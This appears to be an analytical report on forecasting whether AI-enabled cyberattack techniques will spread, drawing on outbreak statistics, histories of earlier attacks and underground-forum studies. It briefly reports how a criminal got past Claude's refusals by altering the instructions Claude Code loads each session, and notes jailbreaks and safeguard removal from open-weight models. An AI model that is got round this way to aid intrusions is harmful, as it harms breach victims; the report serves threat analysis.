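Statisticians call counts overdispersed when they vary more than a Poisson model allows. Edwards and colleagues found overdispersion in the daily counts of 2,253 American data breaches that became public between 2005 and 2015. A Poisson model fitted the counts very badly (p = 8 × 10⁻¹⁰), whereas a negative binomial distribution fitted them well (p = 0.99). That distribution arises when the Poisson rate varies, perhaps because different groups attack different organizations at different rates. They also mention the possibility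 that companies choose to announce breaches on Fridays or before holidays.

Once Edwards and colleagues allowed for the extra variation, they found no increase in the frequency or size of breaches over the decade, although security companies had been reporting sharp rises. The study's data covered only breaches that became public, so a change in how breaches were disclosed could have hidden a real trend.

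In a negative binomial model the rate varies, but one attack doesn't cause another. Publicity could make that happen by bringing in imitators. A Hawkes process allows for it by raising the rate after every attack and letting the increase fade:

rate now = λ₀ + the sum, over all past attacks, of m × e^(−δ × time since that attack)

Here λ₀ is the background rate of attacks, m is the jump in that rate after each attack, and δ is how quickly the jump fades. Dividing m by δ gives the average number of further attacks that each attack directly sets off. Each chain eventually dies out if that number is below one, but if it is above one, attacks can multiply without limit, which is what people fear when they talk about a wave.

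*Cyber risk modeling using a two-phase Hawkes process with external excitation* (Boumezoued, Cherkaoui and Hillairet, 2023) fitted this model to Hackmageddon, a public list of significant cyberattacks that Paolo Passeri compiles using his own judgment. The list had 2,528 attacks for 2021. In the basic model, each attack directly set off 0.61 others on average, so an average chain had about 2.6 attacks.

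Attacks can also cluster because a newly published software flaw gives many attackers the same opportunity. When Boumezoued and colleagues added the publication dates of flaws listed in the American national database to their model, their estimate of contagion fell from 0.61 to 0.36, so about 40% of the apparent contagion had another explanation. In a simulation where the true value was 0.71, a model that ignored outside events estimated 1.04. A forecaster using that model would have concluded that attacks could multiply without limit, when in fact each chain would have died out.

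The remaining 0.36 isn't necessarily imitation either. In the basic model, the extra risk after an attack halves about every 11 hours, and it fades even faster with the flaws included. That leaves a criminal very little time to read about an attack and organize another. The 0.36 seems more likely to come from several victims of the same campaign, or from several attacks that Passeri dated to the same day. In an earlier study of American data breaches, *Multivariate Hawkes process for cyber insurance*, Bessy-Roland, Boumezoued and Hillairet (2020) found that a delayed effect fitted better than an immediate one, which leaves more room for imitation.

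Two or six AI attacks are far too few to estimate λ₀, m and δ separately. A forecaster can still count campaigns instead of victims or reports, and then widen the interval. If each attack sets off an average of 0.61 others, yearly totals typically vary about 2.6 times as much as they would under a Poisson model. If the average is 0.36, they vary about 1.6 times as much.

### Alarm rules

A forecaster who counts cases of a technique each month needs a rule for deciding when a rise matters. The simplest rule is a threshold, such as three or more cases in one month. A cumulative sum, or CUSUM, also detects smaller rises that persist. Each month the forecaster adds the new cases to a running total and subtracts a fixed allowance, without letting the total fall below zero. The rule signals an alarm when the total reaches a set level.

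Suppose a technique causes an average of half a case a month, and the rate then triples to 1.5. With an allowance of one case a month and Poisson counts, the rules compare as follows:

| Rule | Average time to a false alarm | Average time to notice the tripling |
|---|---|---|
| Three or more cases in a month | 5.8 years | 5.2 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 2 | 3.8 years | 3.8 months |
| CUSUM, alarm at 3 | 14.5 years | 5.7 months |

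The CUSUM with the higher alarm level is only about two weeks slower than the threshold and gives far fewer false alarms. The lower level saves almost two months, but a forecaster who used it for 20 techniques would get a false alarm about every ten weeks.

Change-point rules test whether the whole series fits better with a constant rate or with a rate that changed at some date, which the rule estimates. The forecaster doesn't have to guess the new rate in advance. But with few cases the estimated date can be unstable, as it was for the break that Abraham and colleagues found in deepfake incidents.

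Epidemiologists have tested all three kinds of rule on much larger sets of data. Bédubourg and Le Strat (2017), in *Evaluation and comparison of statistical methods for early temporal detection of outbreaks*, ran 21 methods on simulated weekly disease counts with outbreaks added. Five of them show the differences:

| Rule | Quiet weeks with a false alarm | Outbreaks detected | Outbreaks detected in the first week |
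|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold, Poisson | 3.3% | 67.8% | 56.6% |
| Threshold, negative binomial | 0.7% | 44.8% | 36.3% |
| CUSUM | 44.0% | 80.5% | 70.5% |
| Change-point, Poisson | 15.5% | 75.5% | 60.3% |
| Change-point, negative binomial | 4.3% | 50.8% | 29.8% |

Of these five methods, the CUSUM caught the most outbreaks, but it raised an alarm in almost half of the quiet weeks, which would make it useless in practice. Many of these false alarms were probably due to its settings. Bédubourg and Le Strat used recommended or default settings for each method, so the methods did not have equal false-alarm rates. A CUSUM is also better suited to a sustained rise, such as an attack wave, than to the simulated outbreaks, most of which ended within a few weeks.

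*Applying cusum-based methods for the detection of outbreaks of Ross River virus*, a study of a mosquito-borne disease in Western Australia, made a fairer comparison by holding the false-alarm rate fixed. At a rate of 0.5%, a CUSUM designed for overdispersed counts generally took longer to detect outbreaks than a set of simpler rules called EARS. At 0.1% the CUSUM was faster, so the better method depended on how many false alarms the user would accept.

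In Bédubourg and Le Strat's simulations, allowing for overdispersion cut the threshold rule's false alarms by almost four fifths, but the rule then missed more than half of the outbreaks. For AI attacks, a forecaster can avoid some of these misses by grouping related reports before applying any rule. Without grouping, a single campaign with three reported victims in a month would set off the threshold alarm by itself.

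## Comparing with how earlier attack techniques spread

An alarm rule can detect that attacks have become more frequent, but it can't predict whether they will level off at a few dozen a year or keep growing for a decade. To predict that, forecasters usually look at how earlier techniques spread. Of the five below, ransomware took more than twenty years to become common, people copied dependency confusion within days, and criminals appear never to have adopted Rowhammer.

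| Technique | First public description | Earliest well-documented use on real targets | Start of the wave | Peak or plateau | What set the pace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ransomware | 1989 attack; secure method in 1996 | December 1989 | 2012–2013 | Depends on the measure; payments to 2024 peaked in 2023 | Working encryption, ways to collect money and spread the malware |
| SQL injection | December 1998 | February 2002 | 2008 | No reliable count | Tools that found and attacked sites automatically |
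| Dependency confusion | 2020; named in February 2021 | 2020, by a researcher; hostile use in March 2021 | February 2021, if bounty hunters count | A burst in the first weeks | Publicity, rewards and almost no cost |
| Browser cryptojacking | 2011, as an open service | September 2017 | Late 2017 | Around the start of 2018; collapse by 2019 | One ready-made script and the price of one currency |
| Rowhammer | 2014 | None confirmed in public | None | None | Difficulty, and easier ways to get the same result |

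Dates like these are easy to get wrong. *Reaction to New Security Threat Class* (Elovici and Rokach, 2014) measured how quickly researchers and companies responded to five kinds of attack. It dates SQL injection to 1996 in the text and 1998 in the table, though it cites the same 1998 article both times. It dates phishing to 1996 in the text and 1987 in the table. It concludes that industry took one to six years to react with a patent, but the first phishing patent dates from 2004, which is 8 years after one of its start dates for phishing and 17 years after the other.

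In SQL injection, an attacker types database commands into a form on a website, and the site passes them to its database as if they were its own. A hacker using the name rain.forest.puppy described the method in the online magazine *Phrack* in December 1998. According to the US Federal Trade Commission, a visitor used it in February 2002 to read customers' card numbers on the website of the clothing company Guess. The mass attacks came in 2008, once criminals had software that automatically searched for vulnerable sites and attacked them. Nobody can date the peak with much confidence. Katz and Livshits (2018), in *Security*, found very little published evidence of how often attackers use SQL injection.

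*Attributing Hacks* (Liu, Smola and colleagues, 2016) describes how such delays can arise. Skilled hackers keep a new exploit to themselves while there are plenty of vulnerable sites. When those run short, the hackers sell or publish the exploit, other people build it into tools, and less skilled attackers cause a second wave. The number of attacks therefore jumps when a tool comes out, instead of rising steadily. The paper assumes this pattern in its statistical model, although it reports that the model's estimates did respond to real hacking campaigns.

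Browser cryptojacking, in which a web page uses its visitors' computers to mine cryptocurrency without asking them, depended even more on a tool. Browser mining existed in 2011, but it took off only after September 2017, when a company called Coinhive offered a script for mining the currency Monero. The Pirate Bay, a file-sharing site, was running it within days. Coinhive closed in March 2019, after Monero had lost most of its value. In 2020 Said Varlioglu and colleagues revisited 2,770 websites that had been mining before the closure and found that 99% had stopped. Their sample couldn't show how many new sites had started.

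### Ransomware

Between 8 and 12 December 1989, somebody posted several thousand floppy disks from London to computer users in Europe, Africa and Australia. Virus Bulletin (1990), a magazine about computer viruses, reported that the disks held a questionnaire about AIDS and a hidden program. After about 90 restarts, the program scrambled the names of the victim's files and demanded that payment for a software "lease" be sent to a post office box in Panama. The program changed only the names, and an analyst, Jim Bates, soon wrote free software that restored them. But an alert to American AIDS researchers, quoted in the Los Angeles Times' *AIDS Data Disk Has PC-Damaging Virus*, said that all data on affected hard disks had been "DESTROYED". Virus Bulletin later reported that British police had sought a warrant on 18 January for the arrest of an American, Joseph Popp.

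Anyone who took the program apart could find the key that reversed the damage. In 1996 Adam Young and Moti Yung, who had worked on the problem at Columbia University, presented a way to prevent this. The attacker creates two matching keys and puts only the public one in the malware. The malware locks the victim's files with a new random key, locks that key with the public one, and erases the unlocked copy. Only the attacker's private key, which isn't in the malware, can recover the random key. The malware uses a different random key for each victim, so a key that one victim buys won't unlock another's files.

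Young and Yung (2017) recall in *Cryptovirology* that some people saw no advantage in encrypting a victim's data for ransom over wiping the disk, and others insisted that no victim would ever pay. A reviewer of their 2004 book found it of "little practical use". The critics were eventually proved wrong, but a forecaster who agreed with them in 1996 would have been right for about sixteen years.

Criminals don't seem to have worked from the paper. Hernandez-Castro, Cartwright and Stepanova (2017), in *Economic Analysis of Ransomware*, think that malware writers found the idea by accident and improved it mostly by trial and error. In *Cryzip Ransomware Trojan Analysis*, Stewart (2006) counted Cryzip, found that March, as only the third scheme of its kind. The second was PGPcoder, from May 2005, whose encryption Stewart's company had already broken. eWeek's *Cryzip Trojan Encrypts Files, Demands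 Ransom* quoted the security company LURHQ, which had few reports of infections and did not expect a mass threat.

In March 2006, an observer would have had some evidence that cases were becoming more frequent. The gaps between the three cases were 185 months and 10 months, and if cases arrived at a constant rate, the second gap would be that short only about 5% of the time. However, Virus Bulletin's *File encryption blackmail scam returns* (2008) dates the second case to 2004, which raises the figure to between 8% and 13%. With three cases, an error of a year in one date can change the conclusion.

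The observer could also have seen why the schemes were failing. Experts kept breaking the encryption, and LURHQ pointed out that publicity would probably get the accounts that received the ransoms closed. The first obstacle began to weaken in June 2008, when a new version of PGPcoder appeared with encryption that nobody had broken, but the wave did not come for another four or five years.

In *Cutting the Gordian Knot*, Kharraz, Robertson and colleagues collected 1,359 samples from 15 families of ransomware. Seven of the families first appeared between 2012 and 2014, and the researchers cite a rise in attacks of more than 500% in 2013. Only 5% of the samples encrypted files, and most just locked the screen. About 88% collected payment through prepaid vouchers, while 28 samples used Bitcoin. Hernandez-Castro and colleagues say Bitcoin was fundamental to the success of later ransomware, but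 these figures suggest that it contributed more to ransomware's later growth than to its initial rise. The figures count programs rather than victims or money, so they can't establish this conclusively.

CryptoLocker, which SecurityWeek dates to about September 2013, combined the necessary parts: sound encryption, a network of computers that criminals already controlled and could use to spread it, and payment in Bitcoin. Cole (2014) said in *Deputy Attorney General James Cole Delivers Remarks at Press Conference* that it had attacked more than 200,000 computers by April 2014 and collected an estimated $27 million in its first two months. Anyone with that estimate at the end of 2013 had far better grounds for predicting a wave than the earlier cases gave, because it showed that many victims would pay. Police shut down the network in mid-2014, which ended CryptoLocker, but other criminals carried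 on with programs such as CryptoWall.

It is still hard to say whether ransomware has peaked. FinCEN's *Ransomware Trends in Bank Secrecy Act Data Between 2022 and 2024* (2025), which uses reports from American financial institutions, shows a record 1,512 incidents and about $1.1 billion in payments in 2023. In 2024, after police disrupted two large gangs, incidents fell by 2% and payments by a third. The institutions' reports can include payments that were only attempted and miss victims whose banks noticed nothing.

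The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels* covers figures from Chainalysis, a cryptocurrency-tracing company. Gangs claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024. The reported drop in payments is doubtful because it comes from comparing a first count of $820 million for 2025 with a revised count of $892 million for 2024. The first count for 2024 was $813 million, so payments may hardly have changed. In *The Ransomware Decade*, Sarabi, Huang and colleagues (2025) found that nobody had a comprehensive long-term census of ransomware attacks, and built their own dataset from public reports.

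### Dependency confusion

Companies build software partly from packages, some of which they keep private. In certain setups, the program that installs packages also checks a public registry and takes whichever copy has the higher version number. An outsider who learns the name of a private package can publish another under the same name with a higher version number, and the company's computers may install it. In 2020, a public vulnerability record described this installer behavior in pip, Python's standard package installer, and noted that it was intentional.

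On 9 February 2021, the security researcher Alex Birsan announced that he had used the method to run harmless code inside more than 35 organizations, including Apple, Microsoft and PayPal. Companies had paid him more than $130,000 in rewards. Within days, the security company Sonatype found hundreds of imitations on npm, the main public registry for JavaScript. Most seemed to come from people who wanted rewards of their own, and their code did little more than report that it had run. At the start of March, Sonatype found packages that tried to steal password files and give an outsider control of the computer. The companies targeted included Amazon and Slack.

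After the first week, an observer could have known that the method worked against companies with good security teams and that copying it took almost no effort. That was enough to predict a flood of packages but not to predict much harm, since one person can upload dozens of packages and a researcher's test doesn't count as exploitation under CISA's rule. The observer could also have seen that the method had limits, because an attacker needs the names of private packages, registries can delete the copies, and companies can change their settings.

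Clear harm took longer to appear. In May 2022, a set of packages that looked like a serious attack on German companies turned out to belong to a security firm running a test for clients, much as PromptLock later turned out to be a university prototype. In the last week of December 2022, a fake package stole files from computers that had installed a test version of PyTorch, a widely used toolkit for building AI models. Its author also claimed to be a researcher. Imitations appeared within days, but the best-known theft took almost two years. Excluding the bounty hunters, the public record shows scattered attacks that would be hard to call a wave.

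### Rowhammer

Rowhammer exploits a physical weakness in computer memory. If a program reads the same row of memory cells often enough, electrical interference can change data in the neighboring rows, including data the program has no permission to access. In 2014 Yoongu Kim and colleagues tested 129 memory modules from three large manufacturers and found the effect in 110. In March 2015 researchers at Google used it to give an ordinary program full control of a Linux computer.

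Researchers went on to make Rowhammer work on Android phones in 2016 and over a network in 2018. In 2020 and 2021 they bypassed the protections in newer memory. In 2025 they used it on an Nvidia graphics card, where changing a single bit could ruin an AI model's accuracy. Yet no criminal campaign using Rowhammer has been publicly confirmed.

A forecast based on the number of demonstrations would have wrongly predicted widespread attacks. Measuring exposure would have made the error worse, since most of the memory on sale was vulnerable and owners couldn't simply install an update. But an observer in 2015 could also have found reasons for doubt in the researchers' own accounts of the first exploits. The attacker had to get code running on the machine first, success varied from one memory module to the next, and ordinary software flaws offered the same control with less trouble.

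The lack of attacks is as ambiguous here as the scarcity of prompt injection incidents. Katz and Livshits point out that counts can't always distinguish an attack that is unprofitable in itself from one that a defense has made too expensive. The difference matters to anyone considering removing the defense. Some attacks could also have gone unnoticed, because a changed bit looks like an ordinary hardware fault.

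Almost 12 years have passed since Google's Rowhammer exploit without a reported criminal case. The rule of three gives an upper bound of about 0.26 reported cases a year. With the Gamma(0.5, 1 year) prior, the chance of a first report is about 4% in the coming year and about 25% over the next ten years, so it is too early to rule out criminal use. The same calculation at the start of 2004, after fourteen years without a new ransomware scheme, would have given about a 3% chance of one in the following year, and one appeared in 2004 or 2005.

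### Early growth and the ceiling

Forecasters often describe adoption with a logistic curve, which has the shape of a stretched S. Growth is slow at first because few people use the technique. It speeds up as they attract imitators, then slows as the technique runs out of new users or victims. If N is the number of attacks per quarter and K is the ceiling, then:

growth = r × N × (1 − N/K)

While N is far below K, the last factor is close to one, so growth is almost exponential and the ceiling hardly affects the early numbers.

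Take two techniques that both start at one attack a quarter and at first double every quarter. One has a ceiling of 100 attacks a quarter and the other a ceiling of 10,000. After t quarters, the number of attacks is K / (1 + (K − 1) × 2^(−t)), which gives:

| Time since the start | Ceiling of 100 | Ceiling of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| 1 year | 14 | 16 |
| 18 months | 39 | 64 |
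| 2 years | 72 | 250 |
| 3 years | 98 | 2,900 |

After a year the curves differ by two attacks a quarter, but random variation typically moves such a count by about four. Even if every attack were known, a count of 14 would be only 1.14 times as likely under the lower ceiling as under the higher one. The difference becomes fairly clear after 18 months, when the smaller technique is approaching the halfway point of its growth, so analysts can distinguish the ceilings only after much of the rise is over.

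Data from outside the curve, such as the number of vulnerable systems or of victims who could pay, give better estimates of the ceiling. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) uses a model in which a new form of cybercrime has to get past barriers to entry and bottlenecks before competition for resources finally limits it. The ceiling can change. Bitcoin probably raised it for ransomware, and Coinhive's closure lowered it for cryptojacking.

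A logistic curve with a fixed ceiling can't describe either history well. It can't show a decline like cryptojacking's, or a technique like SQL injection staying almost unused for 15 years and then taking off. Liu and colleagues' account of sudden jumps fits SQL injection better. The curve is useful mainly as a warning against assuming that early growth will continue.

Hughes and colleagues also studied criminals' use of generative AI, using a collection of more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found early adoption mostly in fraud and bot accounts, which criminals had already automated heavily, and little change in technical hacking. Adoption could still grow much further, or most of it may have already happened. Anthropic's reports of lone individuals running AI-driven intrusions make it less likely that adoption will level off very low, but they don't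 show where it will level off.

### The trouble with famous waves

Attack techniques that spread leave victims, court cases and histories, while those that don't may leave only a blog post and two sightings. A forecaster who looks only at well-known techniques will therefore greatly overestimate how often techniques spread.

For example, suppose attackers try 200 new techniques on real targets and 10 of them lead to waves of attacks, a true base rate of 5%. If historians remember all 10 of those techniques but only 10 of the 190 failures, half of the 20 techniques on their list led to waves. The odds of a wave on that list are 19 times the true odds, because historians were 19 times as likely to remember a wave as a failure.

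Elovici and Rokach's study shows how the bias arises unintentionally. They chose five threats with distinctive, widely used names so that they could search for publications about them. That was sensible for measuring how quickly researchers respond. But a threat seldom gets a widely used name unless it has lasted, so the five can't be used to estimate how often new threats last. The five techniques in the table above have the same problem. Rowhammer is unusual among failures because academics kept writing about it.

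A technique's later fame also distorts the delays. People remember the AIDS disk as the first ransomware because ransomware caught on after 2012. If it hadn't, few people would cite the disk as an early warning. Researchers rarely look for early examples of techniques that never caught on, but once a technique is famous, they search for earlier examples and often find them, which makes the average delay longer.

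### Building a fairer comparison class

A fairer comparison class starts from a list made before the outcomes were known. A forecaster could take every new technique in the security companies' annual reports for 2015, or search a forum archive for methods that criminals discussed that year. These sources are incomplete, but later fame couldn't have affected which techniques they included.

The forecaster must next decide which event brings a technique into the reference class. Rowhammer belongs in the class if a demonstration is enough, but not if somebody must have tried the technique on a real target. Requiring a real attempt will raise the base rate because it leaves out ideas that attackers ignored. The event should match the evidence for the new case, so a forecaster with one confirmed attempt against a real company should compare that technique with others that had reached step 4.

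Every technique also needs to be followed for the same length of time. Four of the five in the table have a documented use on real targets, and three or four of those eventually became waves, depending on how one counts dependency confusion. Between zero and two did so within three years of first use. Ransomware and SQL injection both took longer. Cryptojacking met the three-year limit counting from Coinhive in 2017, but not from browser mining in 2011. Dependency confusion met it only if bounty hunters count as attackers.

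The base rate can depend even more on what counts as a "technique". If ransomware is a single technique, it is one success out of one. FinCEN identified 267 ransomware variants in reports on incidents from 2022 to 2024, and ten of them accounted for about $1.5 billion of the $2.1 billion in payments. If each variant were a separate technique, and success meant being among those ten, the rate would be 4%. Both figures are valid, but a forecaster who has seen one new strain of malware needs a rate closer to the second.

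"Wave" also needs a threshold, which could be at least ten unrelated operators within three years, with attacks in four consecutive quarters. The exact numbers matter less than choosing them before looking up what happened. It also helps if the person who classifies each case doesn't know which technique the forecast is about, because borderline cases like dependency confusion are easy to classify either way.

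A carefully chosen reference class will usually be small. If 2 of 20 earlier techniques led to waves of attacks, the best estimate for the new one is 10%, but the 95% interval runs from about 1% to 32%. A forecaster might widen the class to narrow the interval, but the added techniques would have less in common with the new one. It makes sense to try two or three reasonable classes and report the range of estimates.

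Indirect prompt injection resembles SQL injection in that both make a system treat outside text as instructions. The resemblance helps explain why the attack is possible, but it is a poor guide to when it will spread. SQL injection had a famous wave about ten years after it was first described, and a forecaster who chose it for that reason would be relying on a single case selected because it succeeded. A better comparison class would include every technique that researchers demonstrated in some earlier period and that somebody then tried on a real target, including techniques that have since been forgotten.

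## Judging whether attackers have reason to adopt the technique

A base rate of 10% is an average over techniques that benefited attackers and techniques that didn't. A forecaster can adjust it for a particular technique by asking whether attackers would be better off using it.

In *Silicon den*, Anderson, Clayton and colleagues (2021) treat cybercriminals as founders of small technology companies. The main difference is that criminals can't raise outside investment. On the security research blog Light Blue Touchpaper, they compare a gang to a "tech startup with the financial infrastructure of an ice-cream stall". A gang has to pay for new ideas out of its profits, so it can't spend years losing money on a technique that might become profitable later.

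Their framework has six stages, and each suggests a question about a new sighting:

| Stage | Question | Useful evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Preconditions | Do the victims, systems and means of payment already exist? | Number of exposed systems that hold money or data |
| Barriers to entry | What skill, equipment or access does a newcomer need? | Free tools, tutorials, the skill of the first attackers |
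| Paths to scale | Can one person attack a thousand victims almost as cheaply as one? | Automation, services for sale |
| Bottlenecks | Which step still takes scarce labor or resources? | Complaints by attackers, jobs they hire for |
| Weak or absent defenders | Who could stop it, and do they have the means and a reason? | Blocked attempts, speed of fixes |
| Limits to growth | What runs out as more criminals join? | Falling prices or income per victim |

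A bad answer to just one of the framework's questions can be enough to keep a technique rare for years. Ransomware already used encryption that nobody could break four or five years before it became widespread. Anderson and colleagues built the framework from case studies and say only that it may help predict which new crimes succeed. It is better suited to finding a technique's weak point than to calculating a probability.

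### Attackers who avoid extra work

A new technique also has to beat whatever the attacker is doing now. *The Work‐Averse Cyberattacker Model* (Allodi, Massacci and Williams, 2021) examines how long attackers wait before they replace an exploit. It assumes that developing an exploit is expensive and that keeping an old one running costs almost nothing, whereas most security advice assumes that attackers will eventually use any flaw they can. Under the paper's assumptions, an attacker does best to wait until the old exploit no longer earns enough, which can take a long time because many system owners are slow to install fixes.

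Under some simplifying assumptions, the best time to introduce the next exploit is:

T = (1/δ) × ln(C/r − M × δ/(λ + δ))

Here C is the cost of developing the exploit, r is the income from each compromised machine, and M is the number of machines that the new exploit can reach and the old one can't. λ is the rate at which owners fix their machines, and δ measures how strongly the attacker prefers money now to money later. The wait is longer if the exploit is expensive and shorter if it can reach many new machines.

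Suppose an exploit costs as much as an attacker earns from 100 machines, and the second term in the brackets comes to 10. Halving the cost shortens the wait by 18%. Halving it again shortens the remaining wait by 27%, and a third halving shortens what is left by 66%. After a fourth, the attacker has no reason to wait. A steady fall in cost can therefore have little visible effect for some time and then bring adoption quickly.

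Allodi and colleagues tested the model on Symantec's records from more than a million machines, with up to three years of attacks on each. They analysed 2.3 million rows, each describing a pair of attacks, the time between them and the number of machines that received both. When the two attacks came close together, the second usually exploited the same flaw as the first. A different flaw became more likely only after about 800 days, and among attacks 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit.

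Attackers also tended to use just one exploit for each version of a program. The clearest exception was a pair of exploits for Internet Explorer 7, but the code for one was essentially a rearranged copy of the other. The second took almost no work to make, so the exception fits the model.

The model explained only about 13% of the variation in how many machines received each pair of attacks, and the results for server software were mixed. Allodi and colleagues acknowledge that a shortage of people who can write exploits might produce a similar pattern, but they doubt this because many sellers compete in the underground markets. The model describes criminals who attack in bulk, so it is a poor guide to spies who choose their targets. The data are from 2013 or earlier, long before AI could write an exploit.

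More recently, Sanabria (2026), in *There's now a Cyber Weapon Index*, had seen little evidence in September that AI-made zero-days were becoming normal. He guessed that opportunistic criminals still earn enough by exploiting flaws that are several years old. He also expected them to adopt AI quickly if it became good enough to carry out an entire attack, because that would save them work.

### What criminals say on their forums

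Hughes and colleagues looked for signs of adoption in the Cambridge Cybercrime Centre's archive of underground forums, where criminals talk to one another. They searched for words such as "GPT", "Claude" and "vibe coding" (having a model write software from plain-language requests). They kept 97,895 threads that began between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and 10 December 2025.

Software grouped the threads into topics so that the researchers could follow each topic over time. Two researchers then studied 3,203 threads closely. They drew 300 at random and 300 from across the topics, and a language model picked the other 2,603 because they seemed to be about AI-assisted coding or hacking. One researcher also read more than 20,000 further discussions. The random samples were essential because the threads that the model picked made AI-assisted coding look far more common than it was.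 Searching for reports of AI attacks can likewise make the attacks look more common than they are.

The people who benefited most from AI were already running automated schemes. They used it to fill spam websites that earn advertising money, to operate social media bots and to talk to the victims of romance scams. Much of the work was still manual, and the schemes were reaching limits on their growth. Spammers complained that Google's AI summaries were taking their visitors, and romance scammers thought they were losing potential victims to chatbots.

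Hacking itself had changed little. Models saved time for people who could already program, mostly on ordinary code, while beginners were better off with ready-made scripts. Many forum users asked for free access to "Dark AI", chatbots supposedly built for crime, but Hughes and colleagues found no significant evidence that anyone had used one successfully. The apparent developers of one such chatbot admitted that a jailbroken ChatGPT, one whose safety rules have been bypassed, would do as well or better. From late 2024, users also complained that jailbreaks were hard to find and often stopped working within a week. The researchers take this as evidence that safeguards work even though people can get around them, because the extra trouble makes it harder to build a business on the models.

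A second sample extends to 10 July 2026. From January, forum members widely adopted Claude for coding, as ordinary software companies were doing, but they used it mostly for the routine parts of illegal businesses. Many announced finished projects and then complained that they couldn't make money from them. The second sample covers only seven more months than the first but has 77,395 more threads. Those months added threads at about four times the earlier monthly rate, so interest was probably growing fast, unless the archive had started collecting more. The researchers read only 575 threads from this sample closely, so their account of 2026 is less well supported.

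Hughes and colleagues found no evidence of major structural disruption in hacking up to mid-2026. They warn that striking cases may be experiments with a new tool that never lead to large-scale harm. They also say that laboratory demonstrations are a poor guide to what criminals adopt, and give Rowhammer as an example.

Their conclusion depends heavily on what they did not find. They argue that if AI were transforming hacking, somebody would be selling tools or tutorials on the forums, because sellers like a fashionable topic and members gain status by showing off. Their method did detect adoption in spam and romance scams, which supports this argument. But they also noticed that discussion of AI-written articles peaked early and then declined, and they suggest people stopped discussing the technique because it worked. A lack of discussion can therefore result from success as well as failure,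 although a successful hacking technique should still have produced an early burst of practical advice.

### Check Point's cases

Check Point Research's *AI Threat Landscape Digest March-April 2026* (2026) is much more alarming. It describes criminals as having moved from planning attacks with AI to having AI carry them out. The report comes from a security company and is based mainly on three operations.

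In the first, one person broke into nine Mexican government agencies between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026. Records that investigators recovered from the attacker's servers show that 1,088 prompts led AI to execute 5,317 commands, about five per prompt. Claude Code helped the attacker break in and move through the networks, and an OpenAI model analysed the stolen data. The breach affected tax, civil registry and patient records, among others. Claude refused the first requests, but the attacker got around this by changing the instructions that Claude Code loads at the start of each session.

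The second, Bissa Scanner, attacks websites in bulk and has more than 900 confirmed victims. Its operator used Claude Code to understand and repair the scanner's code and to decide which victims were most valuable. This use is closer to the ordinary programming help that Hughes and colleagues describe than to an intrusion run by AI.

The third, EvilTokens, is a phishing service with language models built in. After a customer breaks into an email account, the models read up to 5,000 messages, look for payments and draft fraudulent emails in the victim's style. Customers don't need to know anything about AI, which makes EvilTokens a candidate for step 8 on the grading scale (inclusion in a tool that is sold). Its developers kept adding features after researchers exposed it, which suggests that they had customers, though Check Point doesn't say how many.

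Check Point calls the repeated use of Claude Code by unrelated criminals "operational consensus, not coincidence", but two criminal operations are weak evidence of a consensus, and AI ran the intrusions in only one of them. The records from Mexico are much better evidence that the technique works, because they came from the attacker's servers and don't depend on the word of an AI company.

### Do the two accounts conflict?

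Differences in date explain little. Check Point's digest nominally covers March and April 2026, but it includes the Mexican break-ins, which were over by mid-February, and Bissa, which had been running since September 2025. The second forum sample covers this whole period and continues into July.

The populations differ much more. Hughes and colleagues studied forums that anyone can join, and they say they couldn't see invitation-only groups or larger organizations. The person who attacked the Mexican agencies had no need to post on a forum. The forum study might have had the same results even if a hundred skilled people were working the same way in private. Check Point's three operations can't show whether there are a hundred such people or five.

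The two accounts conflict over tools for sale. Hughes and colleagues found no serious criminal tools on the market that incorporated language models, but EvilTokens was advertised in forum posts. Timing may matter, because the researchers' finding comes from the sample that ended in December 2025, and they noticed more AI-related services in 2026. EvilTokens also helps with fraudulent emails, a use where Hughes and colleagues expected AI to make a difference.

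Hughes and colleagues point out that security companies benefit when a few experiments look like a major trend, but these researchers have a position to defend too. Ben Collier co-wrote the forum study, the startup framework and, with Clayton, the paper on "sophisticated" attacks. All three present cybercrime as mostly mundane, so they shouldn't count as independent opinions.

Check Point notes that every operation it documented came to light through the attacker's mistakes or an AI company's monitoring, and none through the victims' own defenses. Careful attackers who run their own models are therefore probably missing from the record. Some capable people seem to have been using AI to run intrusions by early 2026, while ordinary forum members mostly were not. Anthropic's later report of lone individuals running such campaigns suggests that the number of capable people doing this was growing.

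### Falling costs and the open-weight clock

In the model of Allodi and colleagues, attackers wait because exploits are expensive. AI is making exploits cheaper. Software makers often publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, which gives attackers a clue to the flaw. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3, a model anyone can download, turned such fixes into working exploits for six releases of the Firefox browser, at a cost of roughly $1,000 each.

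Even at that price, criminals might leave the exploits unused. A browser that updates itself soon closes the gap, which in the formula means a high λ and a small reward for the new exploit. The criminal also has to lure victims to a malicious page and make money from controlling their browsers, and cheaper code doesn't help much with either. *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?* (Lambert, 2026) describes "Black October", a rush of critical flaws made public in October 2026, as the moment when AI's cyber risks started to materialize. The rush shows how fast people are finding flaws, but finding a flaw is only part of what an attacker needs to do.

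Wider access matters as well as cost. An AI company can monitor its customers, refuse their requests and close their accounts. These controls lose their effect once somebody releases an open-weight model of similar ability, because anyone can download that model, remove its safeguards and run it privately. The time between the release of a company's model and the release of a comparable open-weight model gives a rough estimate of how long a restricted ability takes to become widely available.

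Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, published by the research group Epoch AI in October 2026, estimates how far open-weight models lag behind closed ones by comparing GLM-5.3 with earlier closed models on an index of cybersecurity tests. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, gave a similar estimate in July of 4 to 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months through most of 2025. The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months* reports an estimate of 5.7 months from Lyptus Research.

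The clock also worked reasonably well on a recent case. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three simulated networks. Anthropic's Mythos 5 dated from June 2026, and the weights of the Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, came out about five months later, in November. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

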